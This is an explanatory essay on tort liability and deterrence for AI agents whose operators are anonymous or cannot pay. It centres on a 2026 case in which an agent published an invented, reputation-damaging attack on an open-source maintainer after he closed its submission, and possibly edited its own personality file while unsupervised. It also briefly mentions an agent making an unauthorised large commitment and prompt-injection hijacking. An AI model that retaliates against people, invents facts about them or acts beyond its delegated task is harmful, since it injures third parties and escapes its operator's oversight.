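# Can tort law deter harm by AI agents whose operators are anonymous or cannot pay?

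## AI agents, their operators and how lawsuits are meant to deter harm

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. Examples include careless driving that breaks a stranger's leg and defamation, which means publishing a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Economists and many lawyers hold that such lawsuits deter harm as well as compensate the injured, because people take more care when they expect to pay for the harm they cause.

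The argument that lawsuits deter harm is harder to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as posting, emailing or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or firm that sets it up, gives it instructions and keeps it running. An agent costs little to run, and its operator may be anonymous and have no assets worth seizing. US policy now relies on the deterrence argument anyway. In October, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover agents that go rogue.

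### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. He described the affair in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and it is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Poor code written by AI had begun to swamp matplotlib and similar projects, so its maintainers required that a human who understands the change stand behind every contribution.

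An account called crabby-rathbun, under the name MJ Rathbun, then submitted a small speed improvement. The developer Simon Willison (2026) judged the submission clearly AI-generated and noted that it answered a task labelled "good first issue", a label for beginners' tasks. Shambaugh closed the submission. He explained in his second post that he had written up the task himself so that new programmers could practise on it, and that the write-up had taken him longer than making the change would have.

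The agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and on 11 February published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website. In the post, it attributed his decision to insecurity, ego and prejudice against AI, and mixed invented details with real ones. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his reply. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some readers. He also thought he was unusually well prepared. According to The Shamblog's third post, he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, recognised at once that the author was a machine, and had hours free that day to write his own account.

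Six days after the attack, the operator came forward in an anonymous post, which Shambaugh quoted at length in his fourth post. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had set it up with OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own computer, and had told it to find bugs, fix them, answer comments and blog about its work. They switched between AI models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing. They said they supervised it with "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, they told it to act more professionally. They kept it running for the rest of the six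 days and did not explain why.

The operator came forward without revealing who they were. "I'm not going to tell you who I am," they wrote, in a line quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One commenter there thought that amateur investigators might have worked out the name. Some press coverage is unclear on this point. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* calls the operator anonymous but reports in the same sentence that he "identified himself as the person responsible". The AI Incident Database, a public register of such events, lists the deployer as unknown in *Incident 1373* (2026). Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he saw no use in a witch hunt.

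It remains uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered it or watched it happen and approved, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human posing as one. His best evidence for the first explanation is the account's activity record. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch, and it produced research and long posts too fast for a person to have done them by hand. The agent later posted an apology but the attack stayed online, which suggests that nobody was directing it.

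However, the activity record covers only what the account did on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Steady activity shows that software was running, but the operator could have sent it a message at any point in those 59 hours. Most of the other evidence comes from the operator, who had good reason to play down their part. The victim's 75% is therefore a guess, though a careful and reasonable one.

That 75% covers two possibilities. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a plain text file called SOUL.md, which the operator can write and the agent can edit. The Rathbun file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. Either the operator wrote a quarrelsome character and ignored the likely result, or the agent gradually became quarrelsome by editing its own file while nobody was checking. In both cases, a person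 who read the file and the drafts from time to time could have stepped in.

### Four premises

The argument that a lawsuit, or the fear of one, would have prevented this needs four things to be true:

1. Someone is legally liable for what the agent did.
2. The injured person can find that someone.
3. That someone can pay what a court awards.
4. Knowing all this beforehand, that someone would have taken more care.

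Care here means anything an operator does to make harm less likely, such as reading posts before publication, writing milder instructions, checking the logs, or switching the agent off when something looks wrong.

Within a day of the attack, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. The AI Incident Database archived the post, his first.

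The news site Ars Technica covered Shambaugh's story and printed quotations from him that an AI had made up. This time, readers knew whom to blame. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh called this an example of the system working. It worked without a court because the publisher could be identified and had a reputation to lose.

Large companies are easy to find and can pay. In July 2026 Google failed to get a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google's identity and ability to pay are not in doubt in that case, but the court must still decide whether the law makes it liable.

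The fourth premise, that people respond to incentives, gets less attention than it should, and the Rathbun operator's conduct is some evidence for it. The operator took precautions for their own benefit, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine, with accounts separate from their own, so that it could not leak their personal data. An economist would expect this of someone who would bear the loss from a data leak but not the loss from a harmful post. It suggests that such a person would have read the agent's posts if a bad one would have cost them money.

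But the operator also seems not to have imagined the harm. In a passage that Hacker News readers quoted, they reasoned that at worst maintainers could close the request and block the account. The threat of damages will not deter someone from causing a harm they never thought of, however certain the damages are. Publicity about cases like this one may help by making operators aware of such harms.

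### The standard model of care

Economists have a compact way of stating how liability should work when all four premises hold. Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, lets x stand for what a person spends on care, in money or effort. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each further dollar of care does less than the one before. The harm, if it happens, is h. Society bears two costs, the care and the expected harm, and so the best level of care, written x*, is the one that minimizes

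x + p(x)h.

Put another way, an extra dollar of care is worth spending as long as it cuts expected harm by more than a dollar.

The best level of care is therefore usually not the highest. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care has the lowest total cost, even though high care would prevent more accidents. Deterrence in this tradition aims to minimize that total rather than eliminate harm, so it does not require an operator to spend heavily to prevent a trivial loss.

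Without liability, a person spends nothing on care, because care costs money and brings them no benefit. Two legal rules can change this. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Their private costs are then x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimize, so they choose x*. Under negligence, whoever causes the harm pays only if they took less care than the law requires. If courts set the required care at x*, a person who meets it owes nothing and has no reason to spend more, but would face the whole expected loss if they spent less, so they again choose x*. Shavell credits the proof for both rules to Brown (1973).

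The same arithmetic applies to an agent that publishes on the internet. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance each year of defaming someone and causing $100,000 of damage. Reviewing its posts before publication takes the operator about 15 minutes a week, which costs $300 a year if the operator's time is worth $23 an hour. Review catches most of the dangerous posts and cuts the annual chance of defamation to 0.5%.

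| | Cost of review | Yearly chance of a $100,000 harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 2% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Review | $300 | 0.5% | $500 | $800 |

Review costs $300 a year and reduces expected harm by $1,500. An operator who always pays for the harm will therefore review, because doing so saves $1,200 a year. The incentive is a little stronger under negligence if courts treat review as the required care, because an operator who reviews then pays only the $300, while one who does not can expect to pay $2,000.

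Operators respond to their expected liability, which is the probability of harm, times the probability of being held liable when harm occurs, times the amount they can be made to pay. The example assumes that an operator who causes harm is certain to be held liable and can pay the full $100,000. Shavell says in a footnote that he assumes, for the most part, that injurers can pay. An operator who expects to stay hidden, or who owns very little, has an expected liability below $2,000, and if it is low enough, review is no longer worth $300 to them.

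Another assumption of the model is that only the injurer can prevent the accident. This fits defamation by an agent fairly well. Shambaugh contributed to provoking the attack only by applying his project's rules, and nobody would want him to stop doing that. His precautions with his personal data probably limited the damage, but few people will take such precautions against an unlikely attack by an agent.

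Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only the harm and who caused it, while under negligence it must also determine what care the operator took and what care would have been reasonable. Almost everything known about the supervision of MJ Rathbun comes from the operator's own anonymous account, and an operator who stood to lose $100,000 might have described those weeks differently. Shavell argues that because no court can establish how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, the negligence rule gives drivers no reason to check it more. The same applies to how often an operator checks an agent's logs, unless the software records those checks.

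Negligence also does not limit how many agents people run. Suppose an agent is worth $600 a year to its operator, reviewing its posts costs $300, and even with review it does $500 of expected harm to other people. Running it causes a net loss of $200 a year. Under strict liability, the operator would bear the full $800 and so does not run it. Under negligence, the operator reviews the posts, owes nothing for the remaining harm, and runs the agent for a $300 profit. The net loss from one agent is small, but one person can now manage a hundred, which would raise it to $20,000 a year. Shavell, who derived the general result, notes that negligence is nonetheless the usual rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

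### Deterrence is not compensation

Victims deserve to be paid, and people often defend lawsuits on that ground. But paying victims and preventing harm are separate aims, and a rule can achieve either without the other. Shavell's survey treats the effect of liability on behaviour separately from its role as a sort of insurance for victims.

In the example, a negligence rule that works perfectly leads every operator to review their agents' posts. Five agents in a thousand still defame someone each year, and those five victims collect nothing because the operators took the care the law required. The rule fully achieves deterrence but provides no compensation. A public fund that used general taxes to pay every victim $100,000 would compensate them fully but give operators no new reason to review posts. A fine payable to the state would make operators careful but leave victims with nothing.

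For liability to deter harm, the person who can take precautions must expect, before the harm occurs, to pay an amount that depends on what they do. It is therefore not enough that somebody will pay for the harm.

### Careless and malicious operators

The other distinction is between operators who let harm happen and operators who want it, and whether lawsuits deter has to be assessed separately for each. In his second post, Shambaugh compared a few bad actors running swarms of agents with many badly supervised agents and called this "a distinction with little difference". He is surely right as far as the person under attack is concerned, since the false post is the same either way.

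The standard model describes a careless operator, who gains nothing from the harm. The harm is a by-product of skipping review to save a quarter of an hour a week, and a modest expected liability is enough to outweigh that saving. For a malicious operator who wants the victim's reputation ruined, the harm is the benefit. Harm is also close to certain when someone sets an agent to defame a particular person, compared with a 2% chance for the careless operator. If courts always found the malicious operator and could always collect, the expected liability would be near $100,000, fifty times what the careless operator faces without review. In theory, lawsuits therefore deter malice better than carelessness. But the malicious operator knows in advance that a claim is coming, and will spend on hiding what the careless one might have spent on review. The model omits this because it assumes that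 operators don't choose how easy they are to catch.

Both unintentional and directed harassment by AI agents are likely to become more common. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked publicly whether anyone was collecting examples, and wrote that he expected more of both. Shambaugh worried about the scale of directed harassment, because a person who could once ruin a few lives at a time could reach thousands with a hundred agents.

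By Shambaugh's estimate, the Rathbun operator was probably careless, but that description fits less well the longer the episode went on. Before the attack, the operator had only failed to check on the agent. Once the agent had reported the angry reaction, the operator had good reason to check, but left it running with the post still online. Taking the post down would also have counted as care, since it would have limited the damage, and it would have taken a few minutes.

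## Whether an operator is liable for what an agent publishes or does

Even if the MJ Rathbun operator had used their real name and could have paid damages, Shambaugh would have had to persuade a court that people can be liable for words they neither ordered nor read. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an AI agent's acts (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Lawyers therefore have to reason from rules made for human writers, employees and tools.

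### The elements of a defamation claim

A plaintiff in a US defamation case generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, that the statement reached at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement did harm.

A defamation claim requires a statement that a court could find true or false. Much of what made the Rathbun post unpleasant fails this test. Nobody can prove or disprove that Shambaugh closed the submission out of insecurity, and American courts usually treat guesses about motive as opinion, which the First Amendment protects. But calling a statement an opinion does not always protect it. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court let a wrestling coach sue over a sports column implying that he had lied under oath, because a court could establish whether he had. Shambaugh's claim would have to rest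 on details that the agent invented and that made readers think worse of him.

AI models are prone to inventing facts about people. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, imagine someone asking a model to list a person's crimes and getting back invented offences, with dates. A human with a grudge might just call the person a crook. Invented details do the victim more harm, but they are also easier for the victim's lawyer to disprove.

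Anything on a public website reaches other people, but the court must also decide who published it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US case law that judges often rely on, a person publishes a statement by communicating it intentionally or through a negligent act, such as leaving a letter where others are likely to read it. An operator who gives an agent a website, tells it to blog and doesn't read the drafts has done something similar. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike this operator, a person who leaves a letter out usually knows what is in it.

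Harm is easier to show. Shambaugh's impression that about a quarter of commenters sided with the agent would be some evidence of it, although a court would want witnesses.

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not hold publishers liable for defamation without some fault. Most states require a private plaintiff to prove negligence. A Georgia court applied the negligence test to OpenAI in 2025 by asking whether a reasonable publisher would have acted differently, according to the law firm Benesch.

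An operator who lets an agent write about named people without reading any of the output is in a weak position under that test. Ayres and Balkin argue that people who use current models must take reasonable steps to verify the output before spreading it. They also expect that users may one day be entitled to rely on models that rarely make things up. Models have improved considerably since 2024, so an operator sued today can argue that checking every post is no longer necessary. That argument would not have helped the Rathbun operator much, because the agent's character file included an instruction not to stand down.

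### Public figures and actual malice

Politicians, celebrities and other public figures must also prove "actual malice", a requirement the Supreme Court first set for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, whether or not they acted out of spite. A defendant is reckless only if they actually had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway. The plaintiff must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

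A senator suing for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that the operator knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never read the statement did neither, so not reading, which is negligent towards a private person, is close to a complete defence against a senator. Model companies already have a version of this defence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Can AI Defame?*, lists the argument that false statements a model invents involve no human choice and so cannot amount to actual malice.

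Plaintiffs can get around this, but not easily. Courts accept that someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth can have actual malice. The Supreme Court held this in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), where a newspaper chose not to listen to a tape that might have disproved its story. But a plaintiff has to show that the operator suspected something, and the Rathbun operator's habitual "you respond, dont ask me" looks more like boredom than suspicion. Ayres and Balkin propose that writing a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, should count as actual malice. That seems right, and existing law probably treats it that way already, since someone who writes such a prompt plainly doesn't care whether the output is true.

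Their larger proposal is to drop the state-of-mind test when an AI program produces the speech, and instead hold the people who design and run the program to a standard of reasonable care. They argue that the law protects careless speakers because people who fear lawsuits censor themselves, whereas a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But the person who would pay the damages is human and can be frightened. Someone who wrote their own post about a senator would be liable only for actual malice, but they would be liable for carelessness if their agent wrote the same post. A judge might think that fair, given how much an agent can publish in a day. But *Sullivan* interprets the Constitution, so lower courts cannot simply adopt a different rule.

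*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert 2026) describes one theory of actual malice in the Starbuck suit against Google, which relies on what a chatbot's output allegedly revealed about its maker. An agent's messages to its operator could be stronger evidence of actual malice because they show what the operator had the chance to read.

The issue may also matter in a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case, which is testing how the law handles AI-generated content (Satterfield 2026, *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*). In *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* (1967), the Supreme Court treated the University of Georgia's athletic director as a public figure. He won because a magazine had not made elementary checks before accusing him of fixing a football game. Human editors had read and approved that story. If a court considers the Tennessee coach a public figure, and nobody read the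 AI's words before they appeared, there will be no editor whose doubts the coach can use as evidence.

Shambaugh is probably a private figure. A court can treat someone as a public figure for a single controversy they have chosen to enter, and matplotlib's policy on AI code was controversial. But the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot make someone a public figure by attacking them.

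### English and Canadian law

In England and Canada, a defamation claimant does not have to prove fault. The claimant must show that the defendant published damaging words about them and, in England, that their reputation suffered serious harm. It is then up to the defendant to establish a defence, such as truth. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic sketch about a man called Artemus Jones, whom it thought it had made up. A barrister of that name sued and won, although the writer said he had never heard of him.

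An operator whose agent invents a scandal resembles that newspaper, except that the newspaper's staff chose the words. English judges require a publisher to have been knowingly involved in publishing the words complained of, and an operator could argue that they were involved in running the blog but not in publishing that post. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument, but someone who set up the blog and told the agent to write for it did more than the passive internet providers that have escaped liability on this ground.

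If the operator does count as the publisher, carelessness hurts them in Canada in a way it does not in the US. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), Canada's Supreme Court created a defence of responsible communication for publishers who diligently tried to verify a story of public interest. An operator who read nothing will struggle to use this defence. The operator, who has the logs, must also prove they took care, whereas American negligence rules require the victim to prove that they didn't.

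Claimants in the UK have this advantage but less time to sue. They have one year, compared with two in Florida, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). A 2010 federal statute also prevents American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that would fall short of First Amendment standards, so an English judgment may be worth little against an operator whose assets are all in the United States.

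### Negligent set-up and supervision

American plaintiffs can argue in several ways that an operator is liable for an agent's post. The most promising argument is that the operator's own conduct was at fault. Ayres and Balkin compare the operator to an employer who trains or supervises staff badly. The plaintiff points to the agent's character file, the lack of review and the permission to publish, and the court need not ask what the agent intended.

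Operators will argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. A common response, which Yao discusses in *Acting with AI* (2026), is that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of failure. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but thinks it does little to settle how to divide the blame among an operator, a software developer and a model company. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch is more confident in existing law. He notes that courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where nobody knows exactly how a patient would have done with better treatment, and he argues that AI agents call for adjustments rather than a new system.

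The excuse also weakens with each publicised incident. An operator who copies the Rathbun set-up now cannot claim, as the Rathbun operator could in February 2026, that almost nobody has heard of an agent attacking a volunteer.

Some operators will not deserve to be held liable for what their agents do. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* asks whether a small business with no technical expertise should pay when an outsider hijacks its agent through hidden instructions (prompt injection). Under negligence, the business would not be liable if it had taken reasonable precautions. The victim would then have to seek compensation from the attacker or the firm that made the agent.

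A senator probably couldn't avoid the actual malice rule by suing for negligent supervision instead of defamation. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court applied the rule to a preacher who had sued a magazine for emotional distress, and lower courts generally refuse to let plaintiffs avoid it by relabelling the claim.

### Agents as employees, contractors or tools

Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, operators would face something close to strict liability.

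An employer's liability for an employee's wrong depends on the wrong being committed by another person, and an AI agent is not a person in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. To overcome this obstacle, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, then assign responsibility to the human in charge. They argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human assistant with an AI one. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also propose a legal fiction for tracing human blame through a system that is not a legal person.

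An employer may well have to pay if a delivery driver stops for lunch on the way and hits a cyclist, but usually does not if the driver has taken the van to a wedding in another state. Yao extends this distinction to AI agents. When an agent abandons its operator's goal for one that no human gave it, Yao would end the operator's liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. When the agent chooses an unapproved means to an approved goal, Yao compares the operator to a client who hires an independent contractor. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods unless the client controlled or approved them.

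To tell these situations apart, Yao would have courts read the agent's logs and ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of logged subgoals or actions lead from that goal to the step?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Did it cross a high-risk line, such as affecting a third party, without anyone confirming it?

For the Rathbun post, the answers are roughly yes, doubtful, yes and yes. Blogging about a rejected submission fits the goal the operator set, but researching the maintainer's life and attacking his character fits it poorly. Yao therefore classifies the agent as acting on delegated authority at the start and as drifting when it wrote the attack.

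The contractor comparison has a serious flaw as a deterrent because operators can strengthen their defence by supervising less. A client can leave the methods to a roofer because the roofer is also liable and so has a reason to be careful. An AI agent is not liable and has no bank account to pay damages from. Yao therefore shifts the burden to developers, but this is harder to apply in the Rathbun case, where the operator used OpenClaw, a free program, with models from several companies. Under Yao's approach the operator could still be liable, depending on "how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs". That standard counts against the Rathbun operator, at least from the moment the agent reported the angry reaction.

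Yao relies on logs, which an operator who runs an agent at home can delete. Yao argues that courts should hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging. Courts already do this when a party destroys evidence, and the rule would give operators a reason to keep records.

Treating the agent as a tool is simpler, because the operator is then the one who published, just as someone who sends a letter by drone is the one who sent it. The plaintiff must still prove fault, which depends on how the operator set up and supervised the agent.

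### Leaving a post online after notice

An operator who learns about a defamatory post and leaves it up may be liable even if they were blameless at first. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* imposes liability on someone who knows that defamatory matter is on display on property they control and unreasonably fails to remove it. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California case, someone wrote an insult about a woman on a tavern's lavatory wall. Her husband rang to demand its removal, and the bartender said he would do it when he got round to it. The appeals court held that a jury could find the tavern's owner liable.

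The rule suits AI agents because a court can apply it without explaining how the agent came to write the words. A precise complaint with proof that the statement is false also makes the operator aware of the falsehood, which a public figure who sues has to prove. The rule could apply to the Rathbun operator, who left the post up after hearing of the reaction. The outcome is less clear when a complaint reaches only the agent because the operator has told it to handle comments itself. Courts often treat a human employee's knowledge as the employer's, but a court that regards the agent as a tool may not treat a complaint to the agent as notice to the operator.

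Operators may also invoke Section 230, the federal statute that protects people from liability for hosting what somebody else wrote. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) notes that courts have not settled whether the statute covers AI output. The argument looks weak for an operator because the statute does not protect anyone partly responsible for creating the content.

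### "The AI did it"

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The ban applies to operators as well as developers. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted" and gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

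The bill's practical effect is probably small, although its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), mentions no defendant who had succeeded with the excuse. Its one example of an attempt is from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after flying, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

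The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, although business groups had feared that the bill would also stop defendants from presenting evidence about what the AI did. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. An operator in California can therefore argue that it had no reason to expect the harm, but not that the agent was responsible instead. Yao's proposal to release operators from liability when an agent drifts from its goal seems hard to reconcile with the statute, unless operators present the drift as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.

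The most important ruling on who is legally acting when an AI agent does something came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for a user. The assistant sends screenshots of what the user sees to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's own browser communicates with the shop. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, complaining that the assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent (law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). A lower court barred the assistant from Amazon's site, and the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban.

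The judges reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and that "whoever" means a person. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who had accessed the computer. If the same reasoning applied to tort, an operator who runs OpenClaw on their own computer would be the one who acts. This would be even clearer than for a Perplexity customer, because no company's servers need to direct the software.

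But the court said that it was not deciding tort claims. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), stresses that the assistant could not work without a user's direction, and that the analysis may change for more autonomous agents. The Rathbun agent had been active for eight hours when it published its attack. The judges also read the statute narrowly partly because Amazon's theory might expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an AI browser. They identified the user as the actor in a case where the user was not being sued. When an unlucky user is the defendant, a judge may look harder for a reason not to hold the user liable.

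### Intrusion, fraud and financial loss

Whether an operator is easier to hold liable for other wrongs depends mostly on how much liability for them depends on intent. Copyright is the clearest case. Ayres and Balkin note that a person can infringe without meaning to, and that intent affects only the size of the award, which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful copying. An operator therefore has much less room to contest liability when an agent republishes someone's photographs than when it defames someone.

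Liability is also fairly clear when a business uses an agent to deal with its own customers, as in the Air Canada case. Contracts made by software generally bind the person who deployed it, even if nobody read them, but there are limits. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Yao doubts that such a general request should authorise such a large commitment.

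Computer intrusion is harder to prove against an operator than the Ninth Circuit ruling suggests. The operator may count as the person who accessed the computer, but the statute also requires that the access be intentional. An operator who tells an agent to break into a server meets that test, but one who tells it to fix a bug and later learns that it guessed a password along the way may not. Fraud is harder still to prove, because the plaintiff must usually show that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An operator who didn't read what the agent wrote therefore has much the same defence as against a senator's defamation claim.

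Negligence law works well for physical injury and property damage but often fails for purely financial losses. If an agent's faulty code takes a payment service offline, American courts will usually not let shops that have no prior relationship with the operator recover a day's lost sales. Defamation is an exception, since it protects people against financial loss from damage to their reputation even if they have no prior relationship with the speaker.

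### How often an operator would have to lose

The first premise can hold even if some claims fail. In the earlier example, an unsupervised agent did $2,000 of expected harm a year and reviewing its posts cost $300. Suppose victims always find the operator and collect in full, and an operator who reviews is not negligent and owes nothing. Review is then cheaper if operators who skip it lose more than 15% of the cases against them, because 15% of $2,000 is $300.

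A private person suing over a provably false statement should do much better than that against an operator who read none of the agent's output. A politician might not, unless the operator intended the smear or ignored a complaint. An operator therefore has a strong reason to take care if the agent writes about private people such as volunteers and shopkeepers, but only a weak one if it comments on Congress.

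Because the threshold is low, review can pay for itself even if some operators escape liability in other ways. If victims win six in ten of the cases they bring, review pays for itself as long as they find and sue the operator more than one time in four.

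## Operators who cannot be found

The person behind MJ Rathbun admitted running the agent but withheld their name. An operator who expects to stay anonymous can ignore most of what a court would say about negligence. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) uses the term "disappearing defendant" for anyone who causes harm and escapes liability. Some disappear because nobody can identify them. Others are easy to identify, but the victim decides a lawsuit would cost too much or take too long, cannot prove what caused the harm, or misses the deadline for suing.

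The probability of being held liable, written a, is therefore the product of three chances: that someone identifies the operator, that the victim then sues, and that the suit succeeds. Suppose victims can identify one operator in three, half of those victims sue, and six in ten suits succeed. Although each chance is at least one in three, their product is only 10%, so operators pay nothing for nine harms in ten.

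### How a low chance of liability reduces care

An operator who always pays for harm minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An operator who pays only some of the time minimizes

x + a·p(x)h.

This operator stops spending on care once another dollar would prevent less than 1/a dollars of expected harm. At a = 10%, they take only precautions that prevent at least $10 of expected harm per dollar spent, though any precaution that prevents more than $1 per dollar would benefit society.

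In the earlier example, reviewing an agent's posts costs $300 a year and prevents $1,500 of expected harm. When a is 10%, review saves the operator only $150 in expected damages, so they skip it. Review breaks even for them when a is 20%.

The threshold in the previous section was lower under negligence, at 15%, because an operator who reviews posts owes nothing for the harm that remains. Economists have generally concluded from this that negligence deters defendants who may escape better than strict liability does. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan disagree, because a careless defendant can still avoid paying by showing that the harm would have happened even with proper care. In the example, a quarter of the defamatory posts would have got past a reviewer. If courts excuse the operator for those posts, an operator who skips review risks $1,500 of liability rather than $2,000, and the threshold returns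 to 20%. Courts won't always be able to tell which posts a reviewer would have caught, so the actual threshold is probably between 15% and 20%.

Operators decide whether to take care based on their own estimate of a. An operator who wrongly believes they are untraceable will behave as if a were zero, even if a victim would have an excellent chance of tracing them.

### Raising damages to make up for those who escape

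The classic remedy is to make the operators whom courts hold liable also pay for the harm done by those who escape. Courts can do this by multiplying damages by 1/a, where a is the probability that an operator is held liable. If a is 10%, a court orders ten times the harm, and the operator's expected liability again equals the expected harm. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) makes a related argument about fines. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government can deter cheaply by imposing heavy fines on the few it catches. Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) applies the reasoning to tort. It argues that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm done, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

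The table applies this to the example under strict liability. The last column is the harm of $100,000 times the full multiplier.

| Probability of being held liable | What review saves the operator if damages are $100,000 | Damages at which review starts to pay | Damages with the full multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,500 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $750 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 20% | $300 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
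| 10% | $150 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | $15 | $2,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

At a = 10%, reviewing posts is worthwhile only for an operator with at least $200,000 to lose. Many people who run an agent at home will not have that much, and multiplying damages does not deter someone who could not pay the original sum.

The court must also know a, the chance that the operator is found, which is hard to estimate because the court sees only the cases that reach it. A rough estimate is enough to encourage review, since at a = 10% doubling the damages already makes review worth its cost to the operator. The full tenfold award matters for the decision whether to run the agent at all, because the operator's expected liability then equals the whole $500 of yearly harm that remains after review.

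A bigger difficulty is that operators can change a, their chance of being held liable. Suppose a is 50% for an operator who uses their own name, but the operator can cut it to 5% by spending $50 a year on anonymous accounts and hosting. With damages of $100,000, the named operator who reviews posts expects to spend $550 a year in total, and the hidden operator who reviews nothing expects to spend $150. If courts double all damages, those totals rise to $800 and $250, so hiding saves $550 instead of $400. To remove the advantage, courts would have to base the multiplier on how well each operator hid, which here means awarding twenty times the harm. Judges could at least use evidence of deliberate concealment to identify which operators deserve the larger multiplier.

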